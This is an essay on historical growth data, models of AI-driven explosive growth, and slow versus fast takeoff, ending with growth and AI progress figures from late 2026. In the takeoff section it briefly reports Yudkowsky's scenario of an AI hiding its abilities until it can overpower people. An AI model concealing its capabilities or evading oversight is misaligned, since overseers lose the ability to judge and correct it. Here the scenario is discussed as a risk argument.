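5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000 times

In Roodman's series, world output grows 49-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. If the figure for 1 CE is about right, growth must have been much faster after that date than before it, because no plausible error in the figure for 10,000 BCE is large enough to change that conclusion.

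Christiano provisionally accepted that plausible errors in the population data could remove most of the evidence for acceleration between the rise of farming and 1500. If the economy only doubled between 1 CE and 1500, growth at that rate over the previous 10,000 years would give a roughly 100-fold increase, which is much closer to the record. In Roodman's series the population was 168 million in 1 CE and 438 million in 1500. It would have doubled if the first figure were 219 million, which is 30% higher and well within the ±75% error range. The increase from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE would then be 55-fold, and uncertainty about the population in 10,000 BCE could account for the rest of the difference.

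He pointed out that this also removes some evidence against the smooth curve, since growth in that period, such as the slow first millennium in the table, doesn't fit it well. In his view, the years from 10,000 BCE to 1500 are only about a third of the relevant record, and the periods before and after matter just as much. Growth was much faster after 1500 than in either earlier period.

Garfinkel also looked at archaeological studies that use radiocarbon dates to estimate past populations. Many show isolated bursts of growth in particular regions, which the researchers often link to the start of intensive farming. That would fit a history of jumps. Christiano objected that even if a population stays the same, the number of datable remains may change when people change how they live and what they make. Christiano had also fitted curves to simulated histories with smooth but noisy acceleration,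 and found that these histories often looked like two separate growth rates joined together. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are almost useless for this dispute.

Because the data are so weak, the choice between explanations depends heavily on which seems more plausible beforehand. Christiano favours smooth acceleration partly because it needs fewer parameters. A model with three growth rates and two transition dates can fit almost any rising series, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Another commenter found this argument only mildly persuasive and thought that knowledge of how economies grow should count for more.

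Garfinkel thinks the differences between foraging, farming and industrial societies could explain a one-off change in growth without any long-term trend. Foragers who move around can't accumulate much capital. Farming societies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy, and most of their people had no education. Industrial societies have fossil fuels, modern finance and organised research. Some modern countries have also grown much faster after removing an obstacle such as bad political institutions.

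Christiano answered that a long list of differences makes a sudden jump harder to explain, because something has to make them all change at once. If they changed at different times, growth would speed up gradually. Garfinkel replied that one change could set off others. In economic historian Robert Allen's account, expanding trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines profitable, and this eventually led to organised research. But coal mattered little before the 19th century, and growth had already been rising for centuries. Allen's account therefore explains why growth kept rising after 1800 better than why it began to rise.

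Garfinkel ultimately concluded that a one-off change is at least about as plausible as noisy hyperbolic growth. That seems fair for the years before 1500. Growth clearly accelerated after 1500, but a single long transition would also produce several centuries of acceleration, so the better data from that period don't settle the question either.

### The chance of another jump

In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky guesses that if better data ruled out the smooth curve, a new extrapolation would still give a good chance of explosive growth this century. He agrees with Christiano that past jumps would also be a reason to expect another, but admits that the case would be somewhat weaker, since there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern. Roodman also finds jumps quite plausible, and puts significant weight on the possibility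 that they are all in the past. Garfinkel thinks there is less reason to expect an explosion than others suppose, but his argument is that we know too little about the past, which doesn't exclude another jump.

Christiano counts in doublings of output instead of years, which greatly raises the estimated chance of another jump. There has been one jump in about fifteen doublings, or two if the rise of farming counts, which implies a chance of about 7% to 13% per doubling. At 3.5% growth, output would double four times between 2019 and 2100, so the chance of another jump by 2100 would be roughly 25% to 45%. If we count in years instead, one or two jumps in 12,000 years imply a chance of only about 1% over the same period.

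Two events are far too few for either estimate to be reliable, but counting in doublings makes more sense if larger economies make more attempts to find new ways to grow. Hanson suggests this as one explanation for the timing of new modes. The jump view therefore supports a sizeable chance of another acceleration this century only if jumps depend on the size of the economy, which is close to the assumption behind the smooth curve.

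## What AI could change, and how fast

The usually proposed cause of another acceleration is AI that can do people's work. Since the demographic transition, extra output has mostly stopped producing extra people, but it can still buy computers. If AI running on them could farm, build and do research as well as people can, more output would again mean more workers and researchers.

Davidson argues that because this loop sped up growth when it ran through people, we should expect by default that it will do so again when it runs through AI. A simple production model leads to the same conclusion without relying on the analogy.

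### Why growth would speed up

Let X stand for everything productive that output can buy, such as machines, buildings and computers running AI. Output is then

Y = A × X^β

where A is technology, as before. If β is 1, doubling X doubles output. If β is below 1, doubling X less than doubles output, because production also needs something that money can't make more of. In today's economy that is mainly people, and β is only about 0.3. If AI can do everything people do, then workers become part of X, and β rises towards 1. Land and other fixed inputs would keep it somewhat lower.

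Output can pay for research too. Take Jones's equation for new ideas and put research spending in place of people:

new technology per year = a × research spending × A^c

This makes A rise in step with all past research spending raised to the power r, where r = 1/(1 − c). With the American estimate of c = −2.1, r is 0.32, so each doubling of accumulated research improves technology by about 25%. If fixed shares of output go to research and to buying more X, accumulated research eventually grows in step with X, and

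growth rate of X is proportional to X^(β + r − 1)

Growth therefore speeds up whenever β + r is above 1. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use this condition in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* and point out that β only has to exceed 0.68. The growth exponent for output is B = 1 − 1/(β + r).

| Who does the work | β | β + r | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people, in fixed numbers | 0.3 | 0.62 | −0.61 |
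| AI, with fixed inputs accounting for 32% of output | 0.68 | 1 | 0 |
| AI, with fixed inputs accounting for 10% | 0.9 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| AI, with no fixed inputs | 1 | 1.32 | 0.24 |

The threshold is the same as in Kremer's farming economy, which accelerates with this value of c only if land's share is below about a third. AI would simply remove human labor from the inputs that output can't buy.

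Even the highest B in the table is less than half Roodman's historical estimate. If growth started at 3% a year with B = 0.24, the singularity would be nearly 140 years away. So restoring the loop would not by itself produce explosive growth (GWP growth above 30% a year) this century. The growth rate would also have to jump when the AI arrives.

Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could speed up growth, because computers are much quicker to make than people. They assume that the human brain does about 10^15 operations a second and that AI software is as efficient as the brain. The hardware for one AI worker would then cost about $15,000. In their model, output grows by more than 30% a year if society invests at least a fifth of it, even without technological progress. Western countries have historically saved about that much. This growth is exponential, with B = 0, but about ten times as fast as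 today's.

The result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. At $150,000, society would have to invest its entire output to grow at 30%. The calculation also assumes that the price of hardware stays constant as demand surges, which could make it too optimistic, though falling prices could make it too pessimistic. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, likewise find that automating production alone would have dramatic effects, because machines could then make more machines.

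### How likely, and how much automation it takes

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI arriving by 2100 at about 80%, defining it as AI that raises world growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year. Her colleague Davidson began his 2021 report to check whether economics gave a strong reason to reject such a high number. He found none, and concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". He also considered stagnation highly plausible, because population growth is slowing.

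Most growth economists would probably have given explosive growth a much lower chance. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find, every expert gave at least a 90% chance that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Davidson discounts this because the survey included growth data only for the 20th century, didn't mention advanced AI and had no questions about extreme outcomes. The respondents also rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10. These are good reasons not to treat the survey as decisive, but we still don't know how the experts would have answered better questions.

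Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against placing much confidence in that estimate because it comes from applying economic models to conditions in which nobody has tested them.

These earlier arguments mostly concern AI that can replace people across nearly the whole economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, ask what happens if automation starts with AI research. Their model divides research into sectors, and progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns.

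Three feedbacks can together sustain AI progress even if none could do so alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 7% improvement through better software research. That leads to another 4.9%, then 3.4%, and the process fades. Now suppose each 10% also brings 2% through better chip design and 2% through extra output that pays for research. Each 10% then leads to a further 11%, so each improvement is larger than the last.

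In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, along with just 5% of other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. Full automation is a demanding condition. AI that wrote nearly all the code but still needed people to choose the experiments wouldn't meet it.

### Objections

Some tasks may be hard to automate and limit total output. Suppose a tenth of all tasks still need people, and no amount of other work can make up for them. Everybody can move into that tenth, so output can rise as much as tenfold, but it then stops rising until AI takes over more tasks. The tenfold rise adds less than 5% a year to growth if it takes fifty years, and about 26% a year if it takes ten.

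So bottlenecks limit how far partial automation can raise output, and the speed of automation determines how fast output reaches that limit. Erdil and Besiroglu count a brief surge of this kind as a separate route to explosive growth. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. That condition is far from certain, because the last tasks may well be the hardest to automate.

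Physical limits raise a similar issue. An economy growing at 3.5% a year becomes about thirty times as large in a century, and one growing at 30% a year grows that much in 13 years. A limit at thirty times today's output would end explosive growth but not prevent it. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who appeal to physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. But they accept that land, energy and slow-to-build capital might constrain growth much earlier, and they give this as one reason for their own uncertainty.

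They take regulation more seriously. Governments could restrict AI training or use, but preventing explosive growth would usually require them to coordinate worldwide and keep doing so as training gets cheaper. Any country that dropped out would stand to gain enormously. Regulation therefore seems more likely to delay explosive growth than to prevent it, unless governments come to see AI as dangerous enough to justify lasting cooperation.

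Samuel Hammond argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) that the explosion is a trivial consequence of an assumption about returns. If technology is fixed in the equation above, growth is steady only when β is exactly 1. If β is slightly lower, the growth rate falls towards zero, and if it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite in finite time. Economists call this a knife-edge condition and distrust models that depend on one.

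However, Erdil and Besiroglu let technology improve, so growth in their model accelerates over a wide range of β, from anything above 0.68. Steady growth is the knife-edge case, since it requires β + r to equal exactly 1.

Hammond's objection about r is stronger. The value of 0.32 already reflects that ideas are getting harder to find, but it comes from an economy in which people did the research. AI could multiply research effort far beyond anything in that record, and Hammond expects r to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. If r fell to 0.1, β would have to exceed 0.9. Nobody has data on research at that scale, so this is probably the weakest part of the case for explosive growth.

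Hammond also doubts that increasing returns in one industry lead to increasing returns across the economy. A pizzeria can invest its profits in making pizza more cheaply, but eventually people tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza may not help with hamburgers. Davidson and colleagues partly address this by modelling sectors separately, but their result depends on how much progress in each sector helps the others. Hammond expects a speed-up that could be "quite dramatic" but temporary, and thinks growth is unlikely ever to hold at 30% a year.

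None of these objections concerns ancient population figures. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky points out that the theoretical case for explosive growth would still hold if better data showed the historical curve was wrong. The model above uses modern estimates of r and β, so Garfinkel's doubts about growth before 1500 don't affect its inputs. If those doubts proved right, the model would still lose some support, because the long acceleration is the only evidence that a loop of this kind has ever sped up a whole economy.

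### Slow and fast takeoff

If AI accelerates growth, the change may or may not be gradual enough for people to respond. To distinguish these cases, Christiano (2018) proposed in *Takeoff speeds* that takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and fast otherwise.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff. His main argument is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody usually builds it first, and a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would already transform the economy. He still gives fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

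The smooth historical curve implies a slow takeoff. These are its doublings from the four-year one onwards, with Roodman's B of 0.55.

| Length of doubling | Growth rate when it starts | Years from its start to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 14% | 12.6 |
| 2.7 years | 21% | 8.6 |
| 1.9 years | 31% | 5.9 |
| 1.3 years | 45% | 4.0 |
| 0.9 years | 66% | 2.7 |

When output grows hyperbolically, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last. A four-year doubling is followed immediately by a one-year doubling if 2^(−B) is a quarter, which happens when B = 2. Takeoff is therefore slow for any B up to 2, and Kremer's highest estimate of B was 1.43.

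"Slow" is a misleading word for this, because the singularity comes about 13 years after the four-year doubling starts. A government that waited for that doubling to finish before acting would have about five and a half years until the first one-year doubling began.

A sudden new growth mode could be much faster. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a calculation that helps locate the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. Suppose AI output adds to human output and triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output has grown from almost nothing to 100% of human output, so with a little human growth the total has already doubled. Takeoff is therefore slow if AI output grows less than about threefold a year, and fast if it grows much more quickly.

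In the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano gave a relatively slow example, in which an automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years. Once it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to overall annual growth, and a year or two later it adds 10. Growth would rise abruptly by ordinary standards, but he still thought a fast takeoff unlikely. Takeoff would be fast if Hanson's next mode doubled every two weeks, since it could then go from a thousandth of the old economy to its equal in about 20 weeks.

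There is at least one historical near miss on a longer timescale. In an analysis for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo notes that world output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but hadn't doubled in the 1,200 years before that. The case doesn't strictly count, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was probably recovery.

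Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, thinks output is the wrong thing to watch. In an online discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through *Takeoff speeds* point by point. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI abruptly ended the world. He thought regulation and slow adoption would keep useful AI out of the economy for years. AI that can design a vaccine in an hour adds little if approval takes as long as before. But an AI able to overpower people wouldn't need permission, and it might hide its abilities until it could do so, which would keep them out of the growth figures.

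He also rejected the idea that slightly worse AI must have a slightly smaller effect. The chain reaction in a nuclear pile dies down if each neutron produces 0.999 others, but runs away if each produces 1.001. Chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery of human brains, but far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies will try to make every version of their product useful.

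That is a good reason to expect valuable AI before overwhelmingly powerful AI, but it doesn't guarantee a gap long enough for world output to double. Output can double in that time only if the economy widely adopts the earlier AI. Regulation could prevent explosive growth, but if it holds back only ordinary uses of AI, it slows that adoption and makes a fast takeoff more likely.

### Growth and AI progress in late 2026

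World growth shows no sign of takeoff yet. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reported in October that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026. Hou's (后, 2026) article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, gives the IMF's figures as 3.5% for 2025 and 3.4% for 2027. The dip in 2026 reflects the conflict in the Middle East, which raised energy prices and outweighed the boost from AI investment.

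The evidence on whether AI progress is speeding up is mixed. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But at the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

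Even if METR's estimate held across the whole industry, output wouldn't necessarily grow faster yet. METR measured how quickly models improve at clearly specified tasks, not how much they produce. Businesses have to find uses for a better model and reorganise work around it, and many jobs are hard to specify clearly. The automated sector may also still be too small to affect growth much. If it made up half a percent of the economy and was doubling every year, it would add only half a percentage point to growth.

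So far, AI has affected world output mainly through spending on data centres and equipment. According to Hou, the IMF describes this as a boost to demand and says it is not yet clear whether higher productivity will follow. Such spending can raise growth for a few years without any AI doing a worker's job. The loop in the growth models requires AI that produces enough to pay for more AI, and a growth rate of 3.1% is too coarse a measure for us to tell whether that has begun.
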